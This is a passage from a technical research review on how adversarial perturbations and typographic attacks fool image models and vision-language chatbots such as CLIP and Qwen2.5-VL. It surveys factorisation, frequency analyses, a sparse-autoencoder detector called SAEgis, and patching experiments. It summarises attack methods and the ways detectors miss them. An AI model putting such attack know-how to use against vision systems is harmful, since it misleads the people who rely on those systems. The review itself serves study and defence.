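For PGD, it takes between 36 and 59 components to explain half of the variance and between about 270 and 490 to explain 90%. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a few meaningful directions make up the perturbation, but only the patches, which put the same visible object into every image, come close to this, with two to seven components explaining half of their variance.

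The concentration is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Activations on clean photographs usually vary much more along some directions than others, so a perturbation might look concentrated only because the layer's activations already are. Mikriukov and colleagues don't report the same shares for clean activations or for random noise. Variance also measures how large a component is, not how much it affects the model's answer.

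### Reproducing an attack with one direction

To measure the effect on the answer, they turned to non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in $W$ or $M$, so that components can only add to one another. They set all negative entries of $\tilde\delta$ to zero, extracted three components and scaled each to length 1. Then they took the activations $\tilde x$ of a clean image and added only the part of the perturbation that points along one component $m_i$:

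$$\tilde x + \gamma\,(\tilde\delta \cdot m_i)\, m_i$$

The rest of the network turned the result into class probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$ the image is clean, and at $\gamma = 1$ it contains the component at the same strength as in the real attack.

In every case shown, at least one component, and typically the two most prominent, raised the probability of the target class and lowered that of the original class. Both probabilities changed more slowly than with the whole perturbation. The remaining component usually supported the original class, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of discarding the negative changes. Single PCA components had similar but weaker effects.

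This is good evidence that the target's score depends on a small part of the perturbation. However, the results are average probabilities, so they don't show how many images each component flipped.

The experiment also can't tell a few strong features from many weak ones. A component is a single direction in the layer, but a single direction can be a sum of many features:

$$m_i = \sum_j c_j\, w_j$$

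If 500 SAE latents each contribute a small $c_j$, moving along $m_i$ changes all 500 at once. Factorisation returns them as one component whenever they change together across the attacked images. An attack that one component can reproduce could therefore involve either a strong target-class latent or hundreds of incidental latents that each shift a little.

In one example, Mikriukov and colleagues factorised the activations of ResNet-18 on images of fire trucks before and after attacks towards "taxi". Most components, such as one for windshields, remained after the attacks but highlighted somewhat different parts of the images. BIM also produced a new component that nobody could interpret. After C&W, every component still had a counterpart on the clean images, but the components' order of importance had changed.

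Going by the description, none of the new or altered components looked like a distinctive part of a taxi. This is weak evidence against the idea that attacks activate the target's visible features. But fire trucks and taxis share windshields and wheels, so an attack between them may need few new parts. An attack from zebra to banana would have been a better test.

### Directions that belong to a target

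Mikriukov and colleagues grouped components from different attacks by cosine similarity. When the attacks started from zebra images and targeted the banana class in ResNet-18, one group contained a component from each of the four attack methods. Components from patch attacks usually differed most from the rest.

For the target "taxi" in ResNet-50, the comparison covered attacks from all seven starting classes. Three methods per class and three components per method gave 63 directions. These formed two large groups of about 20 and several small groups of about three. The large groups mixed attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit. Other targets and networks also had at least one large group.

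There are 21 combinations of starting class and method, so a group of about 20 would form if almost every combination contributed one component. The small groups could then be the components that support the original class, with one from each method. If this explanation is right, attacks towards "taxi" share two directions whatever the starting class, and have a third that depends on it.

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that attacks exploit directions specific to the target class, which also fits the view that they use real but non-robust features of that class. Some of the similarity would arise anyway. Suppose the layer feeds directly into a linear classifier with a weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. As in the toy classifiers, the most efficient attack from source $s$ to target $t$ then moves along $w_t - w_s$. If all the weight vectors have the same length and are at right angles,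 then for two different sources

$$\cos\big(w_t - w_s,\; w_t - w_{s'}\big) = \frac{\|w_t\|^2}{2\,\|w_t\|^2} = 0.5$$

Attacks that start from two unrelated classes thus give similar directions just because they target the same output. ResNet-50 comes close to this situation because its activations come from the last block, which is followed only by an average over positions and one linear layer.

Discarding the negative changes strengthens the effect. Suppose each class has its own channels, with positive weights there and zeros elsewhere. In $w_t - w_s$, the source's channels are negative. Setting them to zero leaves only $w_t$, and the cosine between attacks from two sources rises from 0.5 to 1. An attack works partly by suppressing the true class, and the method deletes that part before comparing attacks. Real weights don't separate this cleanly, and the calculation predicts one shared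 direction where the taxi attacks seem to have two, so it can't be the full explanation. But clustering by target is still much weaker evidence in a deep layer with the negative changes discarded than it would be in the middle of the network with both signs kept.

A direction that appears in every attack on a target class may still be inactive in photographs of that class. Suppose the taxi score is the sum of two channels, one that photographs of taxis activate and another that hardly any natural image activates. If small pixel changes raise the second channel more easily, attacks will raise it from every starting class. The resulting direction would be specific to attacks that target "taxi", even though photographs of taxis don't activate it. It could also affect other classes, as in the narrow-headed ViT of Stevinson and colleagues, where an attack from truck to car also moved horse and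 ship.

A simple measurement would distinguish these cases. If $\bar h_{\text{taxi}}$ is the average activation vector on clean photographs of taxis and $\bar h_{\text{other}}$ the average on the other classes, then

$$T(m) = (\bar h_{\text{taxi}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}) \cdot m$$

is large if taxis activate the attack component $m$ more than other objects do, and near zero if they don't. Mikriukov and colleagues had clean photographs of all eight classes but did not compare the attack components with them. With an SAE, one could use Flovik's class averages from the final pooling layer of ResNet-18 in the same way. Until someone makes this comparison, the convolutional results show that attacks have target-specific directions in deep layers but not that these directions are target-class features.

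### When the target is written on the image

A typographic attack on CLIP puts a misleading word on the image. For example, CLIP may classify a cat as a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the photograph. The change is visible and needs no gradient, so the result isn't an adversarial example as defined here, but it does show what a dictionary reveals when the added content is known.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, studied these attacks with a dictionary for the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. They added words to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and compared each latent's average activation with and without the words. They selected the latents whose average rose by more than 1, then included any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected latent. This gave 495 latents, about 1%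 of the dictionary.

Setting these latents to zero restored part of CLIP's accuracy on three sets of images with misleading text. The table also includes Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that learns a token to put before the class name in each caption.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| 495 latents set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
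| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The 25-point gain on Disentangling is strong evidence that much of the error passes through these latents, but some does not, since adding Defense-Prefix raised accuracy by another nine points.

Joseph and colleagues chose the latents for their response to writing, not to the target class. Their rule would miss most target-class latents. If the added words come evenly from 100 class names, a "goose" latent that rises by 5 whenever the word is "goose" rises by only 0.05 on average, far below the threshold of 1. It could enter the list only through the similarity rule. The experiment therefore shows that suppressing general text latents helps, but not whether goose latents also rise.

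*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often five CLIP models name the word written in an image instead of the object shown. On the Disentangling dataset, a ViT-B/16 named the object in 52.2% of cases and the written word in 44.4%, so almost all its errors were the attack's target. The researchers then looked for the attention heads that read text. Heads are parallel units in an attention step, each with its own pattern of which tokens to read. In the text-reading heads, the researchers made the CLS token attend only to itself and ignore the image patches. With this change, the ViT-B/16 named the object in 88.3% of cases and the written word in 11.7%.

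On RTA-100, the same change cut answers that matched the written word from 30.8% to 12.6%, but correct answers rose only from 56.3% to 68.7%, and other wrong answers grew from 12.9% to 18.7%. Removing the evidence for the target therefore does not always restore the true class. This matters when interpreting similar experiments on ordinary adversarial examples that restore only some of the correct answers.

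Liu and colleagues found these heads by testing random directions instead of training a dictionary. *Dyslexify* (2025) had already linked written information to attention heads. It describes simple classifiers trained at every layer to predict either the object or the written word, and a defence that sets the output of the responsible heads to zero.

In a later paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Liu's group did train dictionaries, with a separate set of latents for each head in the last fifth of the layers. They found object latents, which respond to images of similar-looking things, such as mallards or film cameras, and text latents, which respond to images that have little in common except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Many heads contained mostly one kind.

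The researchers identified the text-reading heads by pasting words into photographs and calculating how much each latent's activation depended on the patches with writing, compared with the other patches. Redirecting attention in those heads raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 55.1% to 70.8% on RTA-100 and from 45.6% to 75.8% on Disentangling. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 81.5% to 81.1%.

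Photographs of geese seldom contain the word "goose", so when an attacker writes that word on an image, the text latents that lead CLIP to the goose caption are mostly not the ones that geese activate. A researcher who lists target-class latents by averaging over clean photographs would leave out these text latents and count them as incidental. This matters for invisible attacks too, because CLIP can reach a caption in at least two ways and a gradient attack can use either.

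### Weakening the true class

An attack can also succeed by removing evidence for the correct class. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined this with ConceptLens, a tool that describes an image through individual words. They attacked a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 16/255, and selected airplane images that the network then classified as birds.

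ConceptLens uses ALBEF, a separate model trained on images and captions. ConceptLens hides one word in a caption such as "an image of an airplane with its wings and body in the sky" and records the probability ALBEF assigns to that word based on the image and the rest of the caption. The attack changed the probabilities for "airplane" only slightly, and those for "body" and "sky" more. In two examples, ALBEF's attention to "airplane" weakened, and in one of them its attention to "sky" grew stronger and spread to the main object.

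Chang and colleagues infer that the attacked network relies heavily on body and sky to recognise airplanes. Their evidence is indirect because ALBEF processes the attacked image, not the network's activations. The measurements therefore show how the perturbation affects ALBEF, which may use quite different features from the network. In addition, all the words describe the airplane. "Sky" suits a bird equally well, but none of them refers to feathers or a beak, so the experiment can't show whether evidence for the target increased.

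Chang and colleagues also trained a detector on ALBEF's responses to clean images and tested it on attacks that had all fooled the network. The detector flagged every FGSM image at 16/255, 66% of the C&W images and 52.5% of those from DeepFool, another method that looks for very small perturbations. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.5%. ALBEF's responses to many of the smaller perturbations therefore stayed close to normal, even though the attacked network's output was wrong. An attack can work without a shift in such nameable content, as measured by a second model.

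### The missing test on CLIP

No 2025 or 2026 study, including the preliminary one by Stevinson and colleagues, appears to name the SAE latents that a targeted attack makes more active in CLIP.

Ding and colleagues had named concepts and could have answered part of the question. Their portrait task has only two classes, so even an untargeted attack has only one possible wrong answer. One could check whether the score for "beard" rises when FGSM makes the model classify a woman's portrait as "male". They reported the entropy and an overall distance between clean and attacked scores, but not whether individual concept scores rose or fell.

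The distance does give some information about depth. It is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge:

| Model and dataset | Earliest layer tested | Largest value | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CelebA | 0.178 | 0.225 (layer 4) | 0.119 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 0.070 | 0.070 (layer 0) | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.066 | 0.109 (layer 17) | 0.109 |
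| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.030 | 0.047 (layer 17) | 0.047 |

In ResNet-18, the named concepts change most near the output, which agrees with the growth with depth that Mikriukov and colleagues found in convolutional networks. In the CLIP-style ViT, they change most in the first half of the network. If the attack worked mainly by building up recognisable evidence for the target, one would expect the largest changes in late layers, where such evidence should be clearest. The comparison across layers is only suggestive because Ding and colleagues trained separate concept detectors for each layer, and some may be more sensitive than others.

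Researchers could already use the open CLIP dictionaries to test directly whether the active features belong to the target class. They could attack photographs from several starting classes towards the same target and track three groups of latents across layers: those that clean photographs of the target activate, those that respond to writing, and all the others. Repeating the attacks with a second target would show which changes depend on the target. Recording decreases in activation as well as increases would show how much of the error comes from suppressing the true class.

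## Whether the active features are textures and other low-level patterns

Ding and colleagues found that the FGSM attack changed a CLIP-style ViT most in the first half of its layers. Early layers mostly represent textures and other low-level patterns, so this result fits the idea that attacks work mainly through such patterns.

Evidence for this idea comes from research on whether networks recognise objects by texture or shape, and on how fine-grained perturbations are. Being a texture is different from being fine-grained. A texture is usually defined as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so one bottle is an object but a wall of bottles is a texture. A texture can therefore be coarse, and a fine detail such as a single sharp edge need not be a texture.

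### Texture and shape in image networks

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) popularized the claim that networks rely more on texture than on shape. The study used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time, while people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Small patches are also often enough to classify an ImageNet image. A modified ResNet-50 restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images.

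The preference for texture came largely from the training data. After training on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. It was also more robust to noise and most other distortions, though not to blur. If a network relies on texture, adding a faint trace of something like gibbon fur to a photograph of a panda could be enough to make the network label it a gibbon.

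Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the hybrid images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the supposed texture often includes pieces of outline. They instead removed one cue at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide, it kept only 28%. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the parts of objects. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% with the 6-by-6 grid, so the reliance isn't built into the architecture.

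The 80% figure probably understates the role of texture. In a separate check with nearly the same settings, the filter removed only about half of the images' high-frequency energy. Most of the test images were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, which should make them easier to recognise from incomplete cues.

CLIP seems to depend less on texture than these older networks. Of the models that Burgert and colleagues tested, those trained on both images and text came closest to the human pattern. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 through 65 epochs of training. The model had a strong texture bias and was most sensitive to Gaussian noise early on, and both tendencies weakened as training continued. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026)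 also reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of an image classifier.

CLIP still uses texture, even if its preference for it is weaker. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that the hybrid-image test shows no clear preference for shape across OpenCLIP models, and that sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both contribute to their accuracy. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) similarly found that chatbots that process images tend to answer by shape but retain texture information, which they can use when a prompt asks about texture.

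These studies describe which cues models use to classify unattacked images. An attacker can use any pattern that changes the output, including one that rarely matters on ordinary photographs. CLIP's shift towards shape evidently gives little protection, because the finished model that Xing and colleagues tested still lost nearly all its accuracy to PGD. Texture bias therefore makes it plausible that adversarial images activate low-level features in older convolutional networks, but it doesn't show whether they do so in CLIP.

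### The frequencies of a perturbation

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. To remove detail, one transforms the image, keeps only the waves within a chosen radius of the lowest frequency, and transforms back:

$$x_B = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_B \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $M_B$ is a mask that is 1 for the frequencies to keep and 0 for the rest.

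In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet models on images with the low frequencies removed. The models reached 50% accuracy using the remaining fine detail, which is nearly invisible to people. The researchers also added waves of a single frequency to normal images, and an ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.

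Yin and colleagues also measured the perturbations that PGD produces. Against an ordinary network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which makes them much richer in fine detail than photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies. They concluded that adversarial examples are not strictly a high-frequency phenomenon, and predicted that an attacker who searched only among low frequencies would easily find errors too.

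A recent test on Qwen3-VL-2B, a chatbot that answers questions about images, supports this prediction. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked the model with PGD at 8/255 and, after each step, removed everything outside a chosen frequency band. The attack succeeded on 79% of 400 samples with low frequencies only, 82% with high frequencies only and 81% with no restriction. The model was fragile to begin with, since random noise in any of the bands also changed about half of its answers, but the low-frequency result shows that an attacker doesn't need fine-grained patterns to fool it.

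Vision transformers may be vulnerable at lower frequencies than convolutional networks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed high frequencies from attacked images, then gradually restored them. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same on clean and attacked images when only low frequencies were present. As higher frequencies returned, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For ViT-B/16 and two other transformers, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. The pattern held for FGSM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. All the datasets had small images, so the boundaries between frequency bands may be different for CLIP's 224-pixel inputs.

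*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that, on full ImageNet, PGD perturbations against an ordinary ViT-B/16 were strong at middle frequencies and less concentrated at high frequencies than those against a CIFAR-10 model. This fits the finding in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that attacked CLIP images are sensitive to low-pass filtering. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) had already found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

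The attack method also contributes to the grain that people see in a magnified PGD perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that changes the compressed code of an image-generating model and decodes the result, instead of changing pixels directly. Its perturbations are mostly low-frequency, while ordinary gradient attacks keep more fine detail.

A perturbation's frequency also doesn't show which latents respond to it, so identifying them requires a dictionary. Fine pixel patterns can activate a late-layer latent for faces, and a broad change in brightness can activate a latent for a surface pattern.

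### A detector built from sparse latents

The most detailed evidence from a dictionary comes from SAEgis, an attack detector introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). SAEgis identifies latents that activate more on attacked images than on clean ones. It works on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. The model has a ViT with 32 blocks, a projection that merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector, and a language model that takes these vectors as input (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

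The researchers trained an SAE at each of nine places across the vision encoder, the projection and the language model, using 500,000 samples of ordinary training data. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and uses TopK to keep 64 active per token, so an attack can't raise its L0.

To find the latents that mark an attack, SAEgis first gives each latent $i$ a score on each image $x$:

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t z_{i,t}(x)\,\cdot\,\log\big(1 + n_i(x)\big)$$

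Here $z_{i,t}(x)$ is the latent's activation on image token $t$, and $n_i(x)$ is the number of image tokens on which it is active. A latent that peaks at 2.0 and is active on four tokens scores 3.2, while one with the same peak that is active on 60 tokens scores 8.2. The logarithm keeps widespread latents from completely dominating the ranking. SAEgis then subtracts each latent's average score on clean images from its average on attacked ones and selects the 256 latents with the largest differences.

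For a new image, SAEgis counts how many of the 256 selected latents are active on each image token and averages the counts. If the 256 were an arbitrary sample of the dictionary, the average would be about 0.5, because 64 of 32,768 latents are active at a time. SAEgis flags the image if its average exceeds a threshold that 2% of a separate set of clean images exceed. It needs attacked images to select the latents but not to set the threshold.

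The researchers used three attack methods and images from three datasets. NIPS17, from a competition on adversarial attacks, and LLaVA both contain natural photographs, while the third dataset is a medical collection. For each dataset, the researchers selected latents using 800 clean and 100 attacked images, then tested on 100 of each. When the attack method and dataset were the same for selection and testing, an SAE at the end of the projection detected between 79% and 99% of the attacked images.

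In a test at the projection layer, SAEgis's recall (the share of attacked images it flags) became stable only with at least 128 selected latents. The researchers conclude that attacks typically activate many features together. This fits the idea of many incidental latents, but the detector may also need many latents because a count over only a few varies a lot from image to image. Adding more makes the count steadier even if a handful carry most of the signal. Because the test was run at the projection layer, it also doesn't show whether low-level changes in the first vision block involve as many latents.

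Many of the 256 latents at the projection were the same for all three datasets, whereas two random sets of 256 would share only about two. Medical images and holiday photographs have few objects in common, so the shared latents probably don't represent objects in the original pictures. They could respond to a texture, some other trace of the attack, or a general change in the image vector.

SAEgis, like Joseph and colleagues' work on typographic attacks, selects latents by averaging over attacks with different targets. This favours latents shared across attacks and hides any that rise for only one target. SAEgis could therefore miss target-class latents even if every attack strongly activated some.

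SAEgis also tested whether the SAE's reconstruction error could be used to detect attacks, but the error hardly differed between clean and attacked images. Either attacked activations use mostly the same features as clean ones, or the error is too coarse to reveal the difference. Suppose an attack adds a component that the SAE can't reconstruct, with a twentieth of the activation's length. The error then grows by only 0.25% of the activation's squared length, which is hard to notice if the normal error is around 10%. So a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the dictionary has captured the part of the activation that misleads the model.

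### Latents that carry over to another attack

Selecting latents with one attack method and testing them on another can help distinguish general traces of an attack from those specific to one method. This test is informative for the three methods in SAEgis because two of them are closely related. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), crops the image at random, enlarges the crop, and moves its vector towards that of a target photograph, averaging over three CLIP models. It repeats this for 300 steps, with a budget of 16/255. FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), builds on M-Attack and changes how it matches the two images.

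The third method, SSA-CWA, is older. In its first test on a chatbot, *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used it to push an image's features away from those of the original, without steering them toward any target.

On the NIPS17 photographs, all three attacks shared a large share of the selected latents in the first vision block. M-Attack and FOA-Attack overlapped almost completely there and still overlapped heavily in deeper layers, while SSA-CWA's overlap with the other two shrank with depth. The table shows recall on M-Attack images for detectors that had seen only the SSA-CWA attack. The dense baseline compares an image's raw activation vector with the average vectors of clean and attacked images, without using a dictionary.

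| Detector | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, first vision block | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAE, projection | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAE, three layers combined | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Dense baseline, projection | 4% | 35% | 88% |
| Dense baseline, three layers combined | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The results for FOA-Attack are nearly the same. The SAE at the projection recognised 95% of M-Attack images on NIPS17 when it had seen M-Attack before. The latents in the first block therefore carry over well to a new attack method, but most of those at the projection don't. The researchers also tested the eleventh vision block on the medical images. Recall there was 56%, between the figures for the first block and the projection.

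The researchers suggest that different attacks share low-level changes, such as fine textures and edges, but shift the image's overall content in different ways. The overlap between methods and the recall figures both fit this explanation. The medical images complicate it, because the dense baseline recognised 88% of the new attacks at the same projection layer where the SAE recognised only 30%. The attacks must still have shared a signal at that layer, which either the TopK dictionary lost or the selection rule missed. A drop in shared latents therefore doesn't always mean that the attacks have less in common.

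Sparse features also aren't necessary for recognising a new attack. With all three layers, the dense baseline did as well as the SAEs on photographs and almost as well on medical images. The SAEs did better when the type of image changed. Averaged over such tests, the precision of the combined SAEs (the share of flagged images that had been attacked) was 93%, compared with 71% for the combined dense baseline. In the worst case, where the averages came from medical images and the test was M-Attack on LLaVA photographs, the dense baseline at the projection flagged every image. The selected latents thus seem to separate traces of the attack from the subject of the picture better than raw activations do.

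### Do these latents respond to texture?

The researchers infer the role of texture from layer depth. They did not look at the images that activate the selected latents most, so nobody knows whether a typical one responds to fur, a grid, faint noise or something without a name. Depth is a reasonable hint in this model because, according to the Qwen Team, the first seven vision blocks let a patch exchange information only within a window of 112 by 112 pixels. A latent in the first block therefore can't respond to the layout of a whole photograph. But the window covers a quarter of a 224-pixel image, so it can contain an eye or an entire small object.

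Any attack made of pixel changes must alter the first block's activations before it can alter anything later in the model, and the first block represents those changes mostly as local patterns. Every theory of adversarial examples therefore predicts some low-level change in the first block. The low-level account is the stronger claim that the features involved also occur in ordinary photographs and that the model uses them to choose its answer.

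A latent can activate on attacked images without contributing to the model's error. M-Attack takes small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, and these may leave a characteristic fine texture on every attacked image. A latent that responds to this texture would be excellent for detecting attacks, even if it had no effect on later layers. Testing whether latents contribute to the error requires changing them and checking whether the model's answer changes, which SAEgis does not do.

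The weakness of SSA-CWA is some reason to suspect that the first block contains many such marks. All three methods are transfer attacks, computed on models other than the one they attack. In Li and colleagues' tests, SSA-CWA made GPT-4o describe something close to the target for only 9% of images, while M-Attack succeeded for 95%. The SAEgis paper doesn't report how often either method fooled Qwen2.5-VL. If SSA-CWA mostly failed there too, the researchers selected the latents using mostly failed attacks, and those in the first block still detected 91% of M-Attack images on NIPS17. Such latents would indicate that someone had perturbed the image, whether or not the attack worked.

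Perturbations from the stronger attack, M-Attack, also look less like texture. Li and colleagues found that they concentrated near the centre of the image and, when magnified, showed details related to the target, while those from failed attacks were spread almost uniformly, without clear structure. Cropping was essential for this. When the researchers matched whole images instead, the attacked image came closest to its target in the CLIP models used to compute it, but fooled the chatbots least often. An attack may therefore need to imitate recognisable content to work on an unknown model, even though any pattern that moves the output can work on a known CLIP model.

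This difference limits how far the SAEgis results apply to the attacks on CLIP in the earlier sections, most of which used the target model's own gradients and smaller budgets. The method matters even among attacks that use those gradients, since FGSM changed the number of active latents in ResNet-18 most near the input and PGD changed it most near the output. The task also differs, because SAEgis selects latents while the model describes an image instead of choosing a class. The encoder of Qwen2.5-VL is not CLIP either, but the Qwen Team trained it from scratch, first with CLIP's method of matching images to captions and then together with the language model.

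A low-frequency attack could help separate texture from other traces. One could attack Qwen2.5-VL with PGD restricted to low frequencies, as Wani and colleagues did with its successor, and run the existing detector on the images that fool the model. If the first-block latents stayed inactive on these images, that would mean they respond to fine patterns left by particular attack methods, and something else would have to cause the model's errors. If the latents were as active as before, the images that activate them most would show whether they respond to coarser textures, parts of objects or nothing a person can name.

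## Which of the changed features cause the wrong answer

A latent that changes under attack may not cause the error. It may respond to a mark of the attack that later layers don't use, or its direction may overlap with the one the attack needs, as in the experiments of Stevinson and colleagues. In late layers, some changes may result from the error itself. For example, once the model starts to classify a panda as a gibbon, a latent for treetops might become more active too. To find out which latents cause the error, a researcher has to change them and see what happens to the answer.

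### Swapping latents between the clean and the attacked image

Stevens and colleagues describe a general way to edit latents in a vision transformer. They encode an activation vector with the SAE and set aside the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then they change the latents of interest, decode the result and add the unreconstructed part back. The rest of the network then runs on the edited vector. This edit changes only what the chosen latents contribute, whereas the splice-in test replaced the whole activation with a reconstruction.

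For an attack, the edit can go in either direction. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the clean and attacked activation vectors at the same token and layer, $\Delta z_j$ the change in latent $j$, and $w_j$ its direction. Restoring a set $S$ of latents to their clean values in the attacked image gives

$$h'_{\text{restored}} = h' - \sum_{j \in S} \Delta z_j\, w_j$$

and inserting their attacked values into the clean image gives

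$$h_{\text{inserted}} = h + \sum_{j \in S} \Delta z_j\, w_j$$

Interpretability researchers call such swaps activation patching. Let $M$ be the margin (the target's score minus the true class's score) on the clean image, $M'$ the margin on the attacked image, and $M'_S$ the margin after restoring $S$. The share of the attack's effect that the restoration undoes is

$$R(S) = \frac{M' - M'_S}{M' - M}$$

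In the earlier two-dimensional example, the attack moved the activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.5)$. Restoring the incidental latent, which had changed most, undoes 8% of the effect. Restoring the source and target latents undoes 57%. Restoring all three undoes only 65%, because the rest of the effect comes from the part of the activation that the SAE misses. A study should therefore also report $R$ for the whole dictionary, which is the most that any subset could reasonably be expected to achieve.

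Restoring latents and inserting them can give different answers. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the direction of a patch determines whether it tests necessity or sufficiency. Suppose an attack raises two groups of latents, and either group alone would produce the error. Restoring only one group leaves the error in place, but inserting either one into the clean image produces it. If the error instead requires both groups, restoring either one removes it, but inserting only one does not produce it.

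The result also depends on how much of a change the researcher undoes. When Flovik suppressed a class's dominant latent with increasing strength, accuracy on the class stayed level and then dropped sharply past a threshold. A latent can therefore contribute to an error even if restoring it doesn't change the predicted class. Tracking the margin while restoring the latent in several steps would reveal such contributions.

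The choice of tokens and layers can also hide a cause. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects. At each layer, it swapped the activations of either an object's tokens or the CLS token between an image with two objects and an image with one, and measured how far the answer moved between "two" and "one". As its title says, a token can contain readable information that the model doesn't use there, and a token can affect the answer even when the relevant information can't be read from it. In CLIP, an attack can reach the output through the patch tokens without passing through an early CLS token, so it is safer to edit all tokens first and then narrow the edit.

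As with the splice-in test, every result needs a comparison with random edits of the same size, measured by the length of the vector $\sum_{j \in S} \Delta z_j w_j$, because ten strong latents move the activation much further than ten weak ones. Editing random latents from among those the attack changed tests whether the chosen latents have more effect than the others. Using random directions unrelated to the attack tests whether any edit of that length would have the same effect.

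Restoring a latent to its clean value can have a large effect on the answer even if the latent didn't cause the error. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching can make a direction look important when it distinguishes two inputs but nothing later in the model uses it. Suppose later layers ignore the first coordinate of the activation and read the answer from the second, and the attack moves only the first coordinate, by 1. A latent with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and no threshold rises by 0.8. Restoring it subtracts $(0.64, 0.48)$, which lowers the second coordinate by 0.48. The latent then appears to have caused an error that arose elsewhere. Comparing the edited vector with the clean one would reveal the mistake, because the edit moved the second coordinate away from its clean value.

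### What each account predicts

| Account | Restoring clean values in the attacked image | Inserting attacked values into the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Target-class features | A few target-class latents undo most of the effect, far more than random latents in an edit of equal length | The same few latents produce the error |
| Many incidental features | Target-class latents undo little before the last layers, and the effect shrinks gradually as more incidental latents return to normal | Small groups do little, but several hundred latents together produce the error |
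| Textures and other low-level patterns | Surface-pattern latents in early layers undo most of the effect, and later target-class latents fall back on their own | Surface-pattern latents produce the error and raise the later latents |

It should be easy to tell whether few or many latents cause the change by restoring some of them. If one latent causes the whole change, restoring it undoes all of it, whereas if 500 latents contribute equally, restoring any ten undoes only 2%.

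The low-level account is harder to test, because every pixel attack passes through the early layers, and restoring enough of an early activation always corrects the answer. The account would be supported if restoring surface-pattern latents corrected the answer more often than restoring other early latents, with edits of equal length. It can also be true alongside one of the other accounts. If restoring a texture latent at layer 2 returns a gibbon latent at layer 10 to its clean level, the attack works through both latents.

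### Why top images can mislead about a latent's effect

These experiments depend on grouping latents by name, and the names usually come from the images that activate each latent most. Sometimes the name predicts the latent's effect well. In CLIP ViT-B/16, Stevens and colleagues found a latent at layer 11 that seemed to represent blue feathers. When they reduced it on a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier trained on CLIP's activations changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" latent across a beach scene changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. These are selected examples on ordinary photographs, with no comparison to random latents.

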